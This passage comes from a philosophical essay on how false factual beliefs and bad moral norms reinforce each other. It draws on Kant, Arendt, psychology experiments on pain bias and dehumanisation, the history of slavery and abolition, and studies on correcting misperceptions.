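Huck's sympathy saves Jim, but it does not correct Huck's principles. It never occurs to him that a person cannot be property. He concludes that he is no good at doing right, so he decides to stop trying and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks Huck had a better option, which was to revise his principles in light of what he felt. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this. He went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after seeing what the war did to men, he could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

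Bennett does not think that people should always act on sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over anyway. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone.

Bennett's other two cases show how sympathy can fail. He thinks Himmler felt sympathy but overrode it. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to inner conflict. The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have had no such conflict. Edwards believed that sinners deserve to burn in hell forever, and that the saints in heaven will watch without pity because they will know that God has none. If people can adjust their pity to what they think others deserve, a false belief about that can stop them from feeling any.

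A false belief about what others feel has the same effect. The surgeon could have been very tender-hearted and still seen no sign of pain, because the baby lay perfectly still.

People can also pity the wrong people. Compassion for Nazi killers, or something close to it, may have helped bring about the gas chambers. Himmler watched a shooting at Minsk in August 1941. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general, claimed after the war that he had told a shaken Himmler to look at the eyes of the shooters, because they were finished for the rest of their lives. By his account, Himmler then asked for other ways of killing. Bach-Zelewski had reason to present himself as humane, but the story fits Arendt's account of killers who learned to pity themselves for what they had to watch. Pauer-Studer and Velleman add that if the new methods were any more humane for the victims, it was only to spare German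 troops.

### Judging without rules

Arendt noticed that many of the people who valued moral standards most gave in easily to the Nazis. She thought that people who follow general rules out of habit can exchange them for other rules. Eichmann, for example, could follow the regime's rules as scrupulously as any others. She therefore put her hope in the ability to judge particular cases without a rule. Her model was Kant's account of how people judge something beautiful without relying on a definition of beauty.

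Some people who rescued Jews described their actions in ways that fit this idea. One recalled an early morning when a child who was refused everything except death looked at the rescuer with enormous eyes: "what do you do? I did it, that's all." Another said that it was not even pity, just normal. A third, when asked how she and others had begun, said that they hadn't started; it had started, very gradually.

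Vaccarino Bremner agrees with Arendt that reflective judgement, in which a person starts from a particular case and looks for a concept that fits it, belongs in ethics. But she thinks Arendt was wrong to separate it from general principles, because on Kant's account people use particular cases to form new principles. Her model is Kant's discussion of biology. An observer who expects to explain everything in nature mechanically comes across an organism, in which every part serves the others. Because the organism does not fit this expectation, he forms a new principle for judging organisms.

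She thinks that people can revise their maxims in a similar way. Marisol has dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and talks all evening about her exciting career prospects. Her maxim is to share good news with a friend, which passes Kant's test. If she notices that Lamar is uncomfortable, she may realise that she has been bragging, and so better understand what being a good friend requires. Conversely, the idea that people are ends in themselves may prompt Marisol to pay attention to Lamar's feelings.

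This is the most promising of the methods for correcting a false belief, because it lets people change the description they started with. But they need to come across something that does not fit that description, and then take it seriously. When a man called out from his grave, Landau wondered what a human being was, but he went on shooting people. Marisol does better because she already regards Lamar as a friend whose feelings matter, so she treats his discomfort as a reason to change what she is doing.

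### Was the rescuers' response reasoning?

One rescuer said that helping "was not a question of reasoning", and philosophers have argued about whether the same is true of Huck. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) describes a victory of sympathy over morality as a triumph of irrationality over reason, even when the victory is good. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise because he did not believe he should help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this.

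People can act for a reason without first working through an argument. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road doesn't deliberate, but she can explain afterwards why she braked. The rescuer who said he had decided nothing evidently took in the man at his door because the man was in danger, which is an excellent reason. He must also have reasoned a good deal about how to feed and hide the man until the end of the war. So his response wasn't irrational, but he didn't follow a procedure that he could have taught to a neighbour who saw the man as a dangerous enemy.

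The rescuers' immediate response also does not show that immediate responses are reliable. Suppose fugitives knock on 1,000 doors, and everyone who answers does what seems normal without thinking about it. Fifty people let the fugitive in and 950 shut the door. An interviewer who later talks only to the fifty will hear from every one of them that helping was the normal thing to do. She might infer that people help when they don't stop to think, although 95% of the people who didn't stop to think refused.

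People also can't check their responses just by comparing them with those of someone they admire. The philosophers Terence Cuneo, John Bengson and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a well-established social practice with its own ways of catching errors, such as reflecting on people whom the community regards as moral exemplars. Backes, Eklund and Michaelson reply in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?* that astrology has many exemplars too. They also point out that a moral monster could be perfectly consistent. Kretschmer's comrades had their own idea of an exemplar, and he proudly told his wife that they had called him "a good chap".

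We admire the rescuers because we already know that the people who asked them for help were in danger and had done nothing to deserve it. To find out whether the rescuers' way of responding is reliable, a researcher would have to start with everyone who was asked for help, including those who turned fugitives away. Most of those who refused were probably reluctant to explain themselves to an interviewer.

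## Do false beliefs cause bad norms, or do bad norms cause the false beliefs?

The surgeon who operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic reasoned from a false belief to a wrong decision. If people usually go wrong in this way, their moral reasoning may be sound and they may only need better information. But people can also adopt a practice first, because it suits them or because everyone around them already follows it, and then come to believe whatever would justify it.

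Suppose a town's residents keep newcomers away from the wells, saying that newcomers carry disease. A doctor examines the newcomers and finds them healthy. Some residents then let them use the wells. Others still refuse, saying that the newcomers waste water and, after measurements show they don't, that they are rude. These residents never relied on the belief about disease, so correcting it only changes the reason they give. Kant's test would not help them either, because they would add to their maxim whatever circumstance allowed it to pass.

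The doctor told the two groups of residents apart by changing only their belief. Asking them for their reasons beforehand would not have worked, since everyone would have mentioned disease. Psychologists have tried to do the same, and have also tried changing people's moral judgements to see whether their beliefs change too.

### Changing the belief

In a 1991 study, the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked children, adolescents and young adults to judge acts such as a parent spanking a child who has misbehaved. She then asked them to suppose that a relevant fact was different, for example that spanking teaches children nothing. Their judgements of the act tended to change with the supposed fact, while their general views about harming people did not.

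This resembles Lewis's thought experiment about witches, except that Wainryb questioned real people. Their answers show that they can work out what follows from a belief. But a father who hits his son out of anger could give the same answers as one who sincerely thinks it will do the boy good.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 2,671 participants were told, rather than asked to suppose, that various behaviours were common or uncommon. Participants then revised their views about what other people approve of, as well as their own moral judgements and intentions. The belief came first here, because the researchers supplied it. But the fact that many people do something seldom justifies doing it, so a false belief about what is common can change someone's moral judgement without being a premise in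 their reasoning, where they might have checked it.

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, studied beliefs with more serious consequences. They asked 92 white American adults how much 18 mishaps, such as slamming a hand in a car door, would hurt a particular black or white person. The participants then rated 15 statements about biological differences between black and white people. Eleven of these were false, for example that black people have thicker skin. About 73% of participants thought at least one of the false statements was possibly true. Participants who accepted more of the false statements gave lower pain ratings for the black person than for the white person, while the ratings of those who accepted few showed no such difference.

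The second study involved 222 white medical students and residents. Each read about a black patient and a white patient, one with a broken ankle and the other with a kidney stone. Half the trainees accepted at least one false statement. Those who accepted more than average rated the black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend suitable treatment for the black patient. Suitable treatment meant a narcotic, which most of the ten experienced doctors the researchers consulted had advised. Trainees who accepted few false statements recommended equally suitable treatment for both patients.

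We would expect these results if the trainees reasoned as the surgeon did, from a false belief about a body to a low estimate of pain and then to inadequate treatment. When Hoffman and colleagues accounted for the difference in pain ratings, the false beliefs no longer predicted the difference in treatment.

However, participants in both studies answered the biology questions after rating the pain. Someone who had just given a black patient a low rating might have agreed that black people have thicker skin because it made sense of her rating. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not change them, so the beliefs could have led to the ratings or the ratings to the beliefs. The effects were also small, and the trainees were judging patients on paper.

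Some evidence suggests that hostility was not behind the beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's biological ideas about race were only weakly related, if at all, to their racial attitudes. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that black Americans also assumed that black people feel less pain, and traced the assumption to ideas about status and hardship rather than race itself. If people think hardship toughens people, they will expect anyone their society treats badly to feel less pain. In that case, an unjust arrangement produces the false belief, although nobody adopted the belief to defend the arrangement.

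### Changing the moral judgement

In *What Dilemma*, Liu and Ditto (2013) examined whether moral judgments shape factual beliefs. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by causing one death, and real controversies such as capital punishment. The more wrong participants thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. Whether an act is wrong in itself and what effects it has are separate questions, since someone could consistently oppose executions and also think that they deter murderers.

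Again, a correlation does not show whether the factual belief or the moral judgement came first. So Liu and Ditto also gave participants essays arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself, with no information about its effects. Reading the essays changed what participants believed about its harms and benefits, so the moral judgement must have affected the factual belief.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, suggest that people adjust their factual beliefs to avoid seeing a moral conflict. Someone who opposes executions but thinks they prevent murders has to accept that more people will be murdered if executions are abolished. She avoids this conflict if she comes to believe that executions don't prevent murders. Knowing more may not protect her from this, since according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Liu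 and Ditto found the pattern particularly in people who had strong moral convictions and considered themselves well informed.

False beliefs and bad norms can also reinforce each other. In research by Thomas and colleagues (2016), discussed in a Macmillan teaching guide, participants thought a child left alone was in more danger when the parent had left for a reason they disapproved of, such as meeting a lover, even though the child's surroundings were the same. Thomas and colleagues suggest that exaggerated fears first created a norm against leaving children alone, and that people then exaggerated the danger further to justify condemning parents who broke it, which led them to condemn those parents even more.

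People do not always regard motivated reasoning as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants accepted moral considerations as good grounds for a belief that the evidence did not support, such as the belief that a friend is innocent of a crime. Someone who thinks she owes it to a friend to believe in his innocence may think she owes the same to her country. If so, she will not be embarrassed to learn that she disbelieves reports of its crimes out of loyalty.

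### Animals that people eat

Many people enjoy meat but dislike the thought of animals suffering. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Don't Mind Meat* that such people reduce this conflict by attributing fewer mental capacities to the animals they eat. In the first of three studies, 63 meat-eating students at an Australian university rated 32 animals. The more mental capacities they thought an animal had, the less willing they were to eat it, with a correlation of −0.42. This could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they consider intelligent.

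In the second study, an experiment, 66 meat eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep from 1 to 7 after reading that one would go on grazing and the other would be killed for meat. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one to be killed. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters. The researchers found a correlation of −0.45 in the first study and average ratings of 4.81 and 4.66 in the second, a somewhat smaller difference than in the original.

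In both the original experiment and the replication, participants rated the grazing animal first, so their second ratings might have been lower for some other reason, such as boredom. The third study by Bastian and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Its 120 participants rated one animal, wrote an essay about how meat reaches the supermarket, and then rated another. While writing, half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards and the other half expected apples. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but only from 4.40 to 4.38 among those expecting apples. Both groups did the same tasks, so the difference probably came from what they expected to eat. This study provides the best evidence of the three about the direction of causation, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it.

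An earlier experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had a similar result. Participants who had just eaten dried beef gave a cow lower moral status than those who had eaten dried nuts. Eating beef only indirectly affected how much they thought a cow could suffer.

These participants changed their ratings by a fraction of a point after a few minutes' thought about a meal, and none of them decided that cows feel nothing. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who go through this repeatedly may come to see farm animals differently all the time, and that such perceptions can become part of a culture. They did not test this, but if they are right, people who grow up in that culture will not feel the conflict that produced the belief.

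Beliefs about animals may also affect conduct. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* tested whether people who see more feeling in animals become less willing to harm them for gain. It reports support for this, but mostly from a statistical analysis of the intermediate steps. Some of the overall differences between groups were too uncertain to count as evidence on their own.

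### Harming for gain and harming as punishment

A meat eater benefits from harm to animals and would rather not think about it. An executioner may think his victim deserves the punishment, so he has less reason to deny that the victim can suffer. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this difference in five experiments. They used "dehumanisation" to mean seeing less of a mind in a person, including less ability to plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love or anger.

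The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, the less of a mind the 187 participants saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them. Their approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers did not depend on how much of a mind they saw in them. The second survey, of 101 people, was about drone strikes and showed the same contrast between Iraqi civilians, who died as a side effect, and terrorists, who were the targets.

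In the other three experiments, people imagined harming a stranger, either for money or because he had behaved immorally. The harm was breaking his thumb in the first experiment and pricking his finger with a pin in the other two.

| What Rai and colleagues compared | For money | For immoral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to break his thumb (1 to 7): given a name and personality, or called only "a man" | 3.90, or 4.64 | 4.13, or 4.04 |
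| How human he seemed (1 to 5): without imagining harm, or after imagining it | 4.46, or 3.91 | 3.78, or 3.98 |
| The same, when he was asleep | 2.85, or 2.99 | 2.98, or 3.60 |

Describing a man in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to hurt him for money, but not to punish him. The difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.086). The evidence for the reverse direction is stronger. Participants who imagined hurting a stranger for ten dollars then saw less of a mind in him, while those who imagined punishing a sleeping man saw more.

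Other research conflicts with part of this. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found in three studies that people who felt more outrage at a criminal also dehumanised him more, with correlations mostly around 0.3. A newer study, *‘It’s not just immoral!’*, reports that the more harm a person's behaviour did, the less "evolved" participants rated that person.

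Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dehumanisation. Someone who calls a murderer an animal may be insulting a man he knows to be fully human. Critics complained that Rai and colleagues defined dehumanisation too narrowly, and they answered in their *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018) that the definition's precision was an advantage. Two studies of children also suggest that the measure matters. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* found that children dehumanised peers who broke gender norms, but *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* found no such effect using measures based on human emotions and personality traits.

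The distinction fits Kretschmer, who thought of the Jews as guilty enemies. So violence that people see as moral also depends on factual beliefs, but about what the victims have done. In the experiment with the thumb, participants who imagined punishing the man had read that he recruited poor young women into prostitution. If that had been false, they would have been willing to injure an innocent man.

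Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have done more to reduce the German public's sympathy than to increase Nazi officials' hatred. This is plausible, but imagining a pinprick is very different from taking part in genocide. Landry and colleagues also note that little direct evidence links dehumanisation to mass violence.

### What Kant called rationalising

Kant knew that people could base their beliefs on what they wanted to do. In the *Groundwork*, he wrote that human beings tend to argue against the strict laws of duty, cast doubt on them, and try to make those laws fit their wishes. His word for this was *vernünfteln*, often translated as "rationalising". He thought ordinary people could tell right from wrong well enough, but still needed moral philosophy, partly because of this tendency.

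Martin Sticker, a Kant scholar, examines the idea in *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)* (2021). On his reading, a person who rationalises uses her reason to construct what looks like a justification, and deceives herself in the process, rather than being overcome by her desires. A man who has promised to visit his sick brother might decide that visitors tire the sick, that his brother has plenty of other company, and that a promise made in a hurry hardly counts. Points like these can matter, and he might see nothing wrong with any of them, but he would not have thought of them if he had wanted to go.

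This makes rationalising a more serious problem for Kant's test than an honest mistake. The surgeon's false belief could just as easily have made his maxim fail, and he would have accepted that result. The brother, without quite noticing, chooses his beliefs because they will make his maxim pass. If he tests it more carefully, he may only find better excuses. Kant's advice to examine one's conscience is more useful to him than to the surgeon, since he might still notice how relieved he was to hear that visitors tire the sick.

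Sticker's account also helps explain why decent principles can strengthen people's motive to hold false beliefs. The brother would not need an excuse if he thought promises were unimportant, and the students in Australia would not need to think less of cows if they did not care about animals. Similarly, someone who accepts that he must respect all persons but profits from mistreating some of them has a motive to believe that they are not quite persons or do not really suffer.

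### Slavery and the doctrine of race

Historians have debated a similar question about American slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that racism was a consequence of slavery, not its cause. On his account, planters turned to Africans because they were the cheapest workers available. Winthrop Jordan replied in *White over Black* (1968) that English people already had contemptuous ideas about Africans, and that slavery and prejudice probably strengthened each other.

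A 1667 Virginia law supports Williams on one point. Some colonists had justified slavery by saying that Africans were heathens, which raised the question of whether enslaved converts to Christianity had to be freed. The colony's assembly declared that baptism did not change anyone's status. The justification no longer applied to converts, but their owners kept them enslaved, just as some residents of the imaginary town kept newcomers from the wells.

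In a 1990 essay, the historian Barbara Fields connects the doctrine of race with the American belief in liberty. In a society where almost everyone had a superior, people did not need a special theory to explain why some were unfree, but Americans needed one once they had declared that all men had an inalienable right to liberty. The doctrine that black people were naturally unfit for freedom allowed Americans to keep holding slaves without giving up that principle.

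Hoffman and colleagues describe nineteenth-century physicians who claimed that black people had thicker skulls and less sensitive nerves. One of them, Samuel Cartwright, wrote that a disease made black people unable to feel pain when punished. According to *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare*, the gynaecologist James Marion Sims operated on enslaved women without anaesthesia because he falsely assumed that black people felt less pain.

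Slaveholders' behaviour gives a reason to doubt that such beliefs guided them. If they had believed that the people they enslaved could not feel a whip, they would have had little use for whipping as a punishment. They relied on the pain when they wanted obedience and played it down when someone questioned the cruelty. Someone reasoning honestly from the belief would have applied it even when it was inconvenient.

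Philosophers call such beliefs ideology. In *Racism, Moralism, and Social Criticism* (2014), Tommie Shelby describes ideologies as widely held beliefs that misrepresent social reality and thereby help to bring about or maintain injustice. Both conditions are necessary. A false belief about the distance to the moon is not ideological, because no unjust arrangement depends on it. A belief that arose from self-interest may still be true, so a critic still has to refute it. On this account, people can sincerely hold ideological beliefs, because whether a belief is ideological depends on its role in supporting injustice.

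Sally Haslanger thinks this puts too much weight on beliefs. In her view, ideology also includes the concepts, habits and shared meanings that people use to coordinate with one another, often without thinking about them. These can mislead people even when their beliefs are true, because an unjust practice can make beliefs about its victims true. For example, several slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. A visitor who reported that few of them could read would have been right, but badly wrong to take this as evidence of what they were capable of learning.

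In "White Ignorance" (2007), Charles Mills described ignorance caused by racial domination. It includes false beliefs and things people never learn, such as what an enslaved person would have told them if they had listened. Mills allowed that people can share in this ignorance without being racist, by relying on the books, memories and testimony available in their society.

These theories have to explain how a belief can spread because it supports a social arrangement. Michael Rosen, a political philosopher, made this point in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996). The belief that black people were inferior was useful to slaveholders, but its usefulness alone doesn't explain why people held it, just as rain's usefulness to farmers doesn't explain why it falls. The experiments provide part of the explanation. People who benefit from a practice shift their beliefs a little in its favour, as those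 expecting roast beef did, and if most people who write books and teach children benefit from it, these small shifts can add up. But this falls far short of explaining a doctrine that lasted for centuries.

### Inventing a belief and inheriting it

In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto distinguish several stages in how people's values shape their factual beliefs. People first come to see an issue in moral terms. They then construct what look like factual reasons for their moral judgement, and the people around them reinforce the result. Someone who constructs these reasons and someone who later hears them may hold the same belief, but they reached it in very different ways.

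A planter who does not want to pay for blankets might tell himself that his slaves do not feel the cold as he does. His daughter hears this throughout her childhood, sees that the slaves have no blankets, and has no reason to think her father is deceiving himself. When she later runs the plantation, she buys no blankets either, and she would be sincerely puzzled if anyone called her cruel. The father's conduct led him to the false belief, which then led his daughter to the same conduct.

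She may also find support for the belief in what she sees. Tworek and Cimpian ran five studies with 629 children and adults to examine why people tend to think that what is typical is good. Their results suggest that people explain common patterns by the nature of the things involved, for example that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and then conclude that the pattern is as it should be. A child who sees only black people working in the fields may similarly make the mistake of supposing that something about them suits them to it, even if she has no selfish motive and nobody has taught her to think so.

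The medical trainees seem closer to the daughter than to the father. They had no obvious interest in believing that black people have thicker skin, and it is unlikely that each of them invented the idea independently. Some may have heard it from teachers. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, about 40% of first-year students thought it was at least possibly true, compared with 25% of residents. These were different people, and there were only 28 residents, so the comparison does not prove that training corrected anyone. But the difference is what we would expect if many trainees had picked up the belief without having a motive to hold it.

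This difference affects what moral reasoning can do. The daughter could use Kant's test well if someone showed her that the slaves were cold, because her maxim would then have to include that fact. Her father already had the evidence and had explained it away. If someone refuted his belief, he might replace it with another, such as that blankets make people lazy. Making blankets cheap, or taking away his power over the people who need them, might be a more effective way to change what he does.

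But inheriting the belief does not keep the daughter innocent. Once she takes over the plantation, the belief saves her money too, so she has the same motive as her father to protect it. If an enslaved woman tells her that the children are too cold to sleep, she can go and look, or decide that slaves always complain. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* points out that people in moral disputes often disagree about whom to trust as well as about the facts. The daughter grew up hearing that slaves were not to be trusted, and if she dismisses the complaint for that reason, she may still be making an honest mistake. But the mistake is probably not honest if she would have believed the same woman's report that a neighbour was stealing her chickens.

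## What corrects a false belief that a whole community shares?

The planter's daughter believed what her father told her about the cold because children have to rely on what others tell them. Adults often do too, since few can check for themselves whether a medicine is safe or a foreign government is preparing for war. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, has argued since 2002 that ethics should pay more attention to this dependence, in a field he calls social moral epistemology. According to Duke University's *Philosophy Faculty Database*, he defines it as the systematic comparison of institutions and social practices by how they influence the beliefs people use in moral judgement, reasoning and feeling.

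### Depending on other people for the facts

Times and Seasons' *Mormonism, Liberalism, and Social Epistemology* (2004) summarises Buchanan's argument that societies should have institutions that make dangerous errors less likely to last. These include freedom of thought, expression and association, and choosing authorities for merit rather than birth or race. Buchanan argues that people know far more when they specialise and defer to authorities than any of them could find out alone, so he rejects the idea of trusting nobody and rebuilding one's knowledge from scratch. But authorities can be horribly wrong, and someone who trusts them may join in a lynching or a genocide because of what they taught her, or ruin herself, as many Germans did by believing the Nazis.

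Buchanan grew up in the segregated American South, one of his main examples. White children there heard from parents, teachers and ministers that their race was superior. A child who doubted her minister could ask her teacher, but she would hear the same thing. If five advisers each have a 20% chance of being wrong and reached their views independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are all repeating one book, the chance is 1 in 5. The child cannot easily tell these situations apart, because in both she hears five sincere people agree.

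Buchanan argues that even people who care little about freedom for its own sake have a reason to want liberal institutions if they want to avoid committing an atrocity by mistake. But a right to free speech does little to correct people who have learned not to trust the speaker. The South of Buchanan's childhood already had a constitution that guaranteed free speech, but white schools did not hire black teachers and officials kept most black citizens off the voting rolls, so the people best placed to contradict the lesson rarely held a position in which white children would listen to them.

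Buchanan (2021), in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it*, argues that people can understand the correct principles of justice, be committed to them and have the influence to act on them, and still help perpetuate injustice. They may believe their society has made more progress than it has, or that further progress is impossible. The political philosopher Rainer Forst (2021), however, argues in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It* that someone who cannot recognise serious injustice around her has only a superficial grasp of what justice means. For example, she may think rights on paper are enough for justice, even if people cannot use them.

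Suppose a woman believes that the courts in her city treat everyone alike, and a newspaper reports that black defendants get longer sentences for the same offences. If she is appalled and wants the sentences reviewed, Buchanan is right about her, because she lacked only the information. If she decides that the defendants must have deserved it, Forst's diagnosis fits better. Before the report appeared, nobody could have told which account fitted her, and she might not have known herself.

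### Why argument did not persuade slaveholders

Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, studies the abolition of slavery to find out how societies have corrected their moral beliefs. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she argues that traditional philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed to persuade slavery's defenders. Both sides could accept the rule but disagree about how it required them to treat people whom slaveholders considered unfit for freedom. If an abolitionist asked a slaveholder to imagine himself enslaved, the slaveholder could answer that he would need a master if he were that sort of person.

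Bias affected abolitionists too. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson discusses the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights immediately, but he feared that freeing all slaves at once would wreck the economy and ruin their owners. He therefore proposed a plan that would have kept most people born into slavery enslaved for decades. This plan put the burden of the transition on the slaves, who would have worked for years without pay, even if emancipation raised practical difficulties that women's rights did not.

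Anderson says many slaveholders sincerely believed that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, and filled volumes with this claim. Yet enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south to ask to be enslaved. Other enslaved people resisted where they were, by leaving the plantation without a pass, breaking tools, or killing and roasting their owner's pigs. Anderson thinks moral principles are those that people can will together, so she treats each of these acts as a declaration that the person did not accept slavery.

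People's refusal to accept a rule is not enough to show that the rule is wrong, because slaveholders refused to accept emancipation too, and eventually fought a war over it. But the slaves' resistance was also evidence about a matter of fact. Their owners said they were content, and their running away showed that they were not. The slaveholders' resistance refuted no similar claim, since nobody had said that they would enjoy emancipation.

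Even this evidence did not convince everyone. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, the physician who thought a disease made black people unable to feel pain when punished, described another disease that supposedly made slaves run away. Anderson argues that powerful people can ignore criticism as long as they can carry on as before. She therefore emphasises contention, her term for refusing to cooperate with a rule and disrupting its ordinary working, as well as arguing against it. Abolitionists, for example, organised petitions and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Anderson compares such methods to double-blind trials, which make wishful thinking less likely to decide the result but do not guarantee that it is true.

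Contention can also make people notice something they have always done. John Newton was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the slave trade when he worked in it. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses a lecture by Anderson.

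Moral argument did sometimes work on slaveholders. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how an antislavery argument shook William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder. His community ostracised him, and he left the South for Ohio. Abolitionist writings were also hard to get in the South. Moral argument's poor record there does not show that it could never have persuaded people, because few slaveholders encountered it and those who agreed with it had a great deal to lose.

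### Trying out free labour

Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would not work unless forced. Nobody could settle this by reasoning alone. When the British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, proposed emancipation to Parliament in 1833, he called it a "mighty experiment", according to the historical publisher Readex. Emancipation began in August 1834 for some 800,000 people, although most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

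Whether emancipation corrected the belief that freed people would not work depended on what people counted as work. Sugar production in Jamaica fell after 1838, and planters took this as proof that they had been right. But many freed people had left the estates to grow food on their own plots and sell it at market. Someone who looked only at sugar production could end up more convinced of the false belief than before.

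Anderson therefore thinks that everyone affected by such an experiment should help design it and interpret its results. Anderson argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of free labour and so changed what others understood freedom to mean. They gained more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the basis of moral argument alone. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about black people, but a century later white children in the South were still learning to believe that their race was superior.

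### How much did moral argument achieve?

Anderson draws broad conclusions from one kind of case, and British abolition fits them less well than American abolition. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it unalterable. A small group of activists in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, and in 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against it. Few of them stood to gain anything, and no strike or revolt had disrupted their own lives. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments helped to end slavery and, later, colonial rule.

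Religious argument also mattered. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, places the change within the history of Protestantism, which the change also deeply altered. In the United States, moderate opponents of slavery such as Francis Wayland and William Ellery Channing could not rest their case on a literal reading of the Bible. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress*, they argued that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times but had since become a sin. This unorthodox idea committed them to a theory of moral progress. They started from a premise they shared with slaveholders and revised it when it conflicted with their judgement of slavery, much as people do in reflective judgement.

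In Asterisk's *Making sense of moral change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that people could see that slavery was wrong but accepted it as the way the world worked. He thinks the British campaign against it began when it did because the American Revolution and its aftermath created new political and moral values. If he is right, many Britons had already judged slavery correctly, but the belief that nothing could be done held them back. That belief is an empirical premise, and an example of the pessimism that Buchanan warns about. The campaign itself was evidence against this belief, since every petition showed that other people wanted change.

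Moral argument probably achieved more in Britain than Anderson's American case suggests. But it mainly persuaded people who owned no slaves, and they also needed facts about the trade. They got these from sailors and from former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his autobiography in 1789.

### Experiments on correcting beliefs

Historians cannot test by experiment how much difference the petitions made to abolition. Political scientists and economists have run experiments on smaller corrections, with mixed results. Americans, for example, tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In a study described by Good Authority, a political science site, they estimated that 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the actual share was 12%.

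Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested whether learning the true number of immigrants softens people's views on immigration, as it should if they oppose it because they think there are so many immigrants. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, they showed accurate figures to some participants and not others. The information changed what people believed about the number of immigrants, but it did not consistently change their views about the effects of immigration or how much of it there should be. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 percentage points among participants who saw the correct figure, and by 11 among those whose estimates the researchers explicitly corrected.

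These corrections may have targeted the wrong belief. In *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave American participants five statistics about how many immigrants there are and what they are like, such as how many are unemployed or in prison. The statistics improved attitudes towards immigrants, especially among people who had started with more negative views, and an effect remained a month later. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) also corrected a belief about what immigrants do, by telling Americans how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, but found only a muted effect. They connect this with motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people who lose one reason for their view turn to another, as did the residents who kept newcomers from the wells.

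Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott had more success correcting a different kind of belief, about what other people think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) reports their experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, who met in groups of about 30. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many others in his group did. About 87% agreed, but nearly three quarters of the men underestimated the support in their group. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group.

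| What the men did or later reported | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up their wives for a job-matching service instead of taking a gift card | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, three to five months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The researchers found no clear difference by then in how many wives actually had jobs outside the home. Still, the other changes were large for one piece of information.

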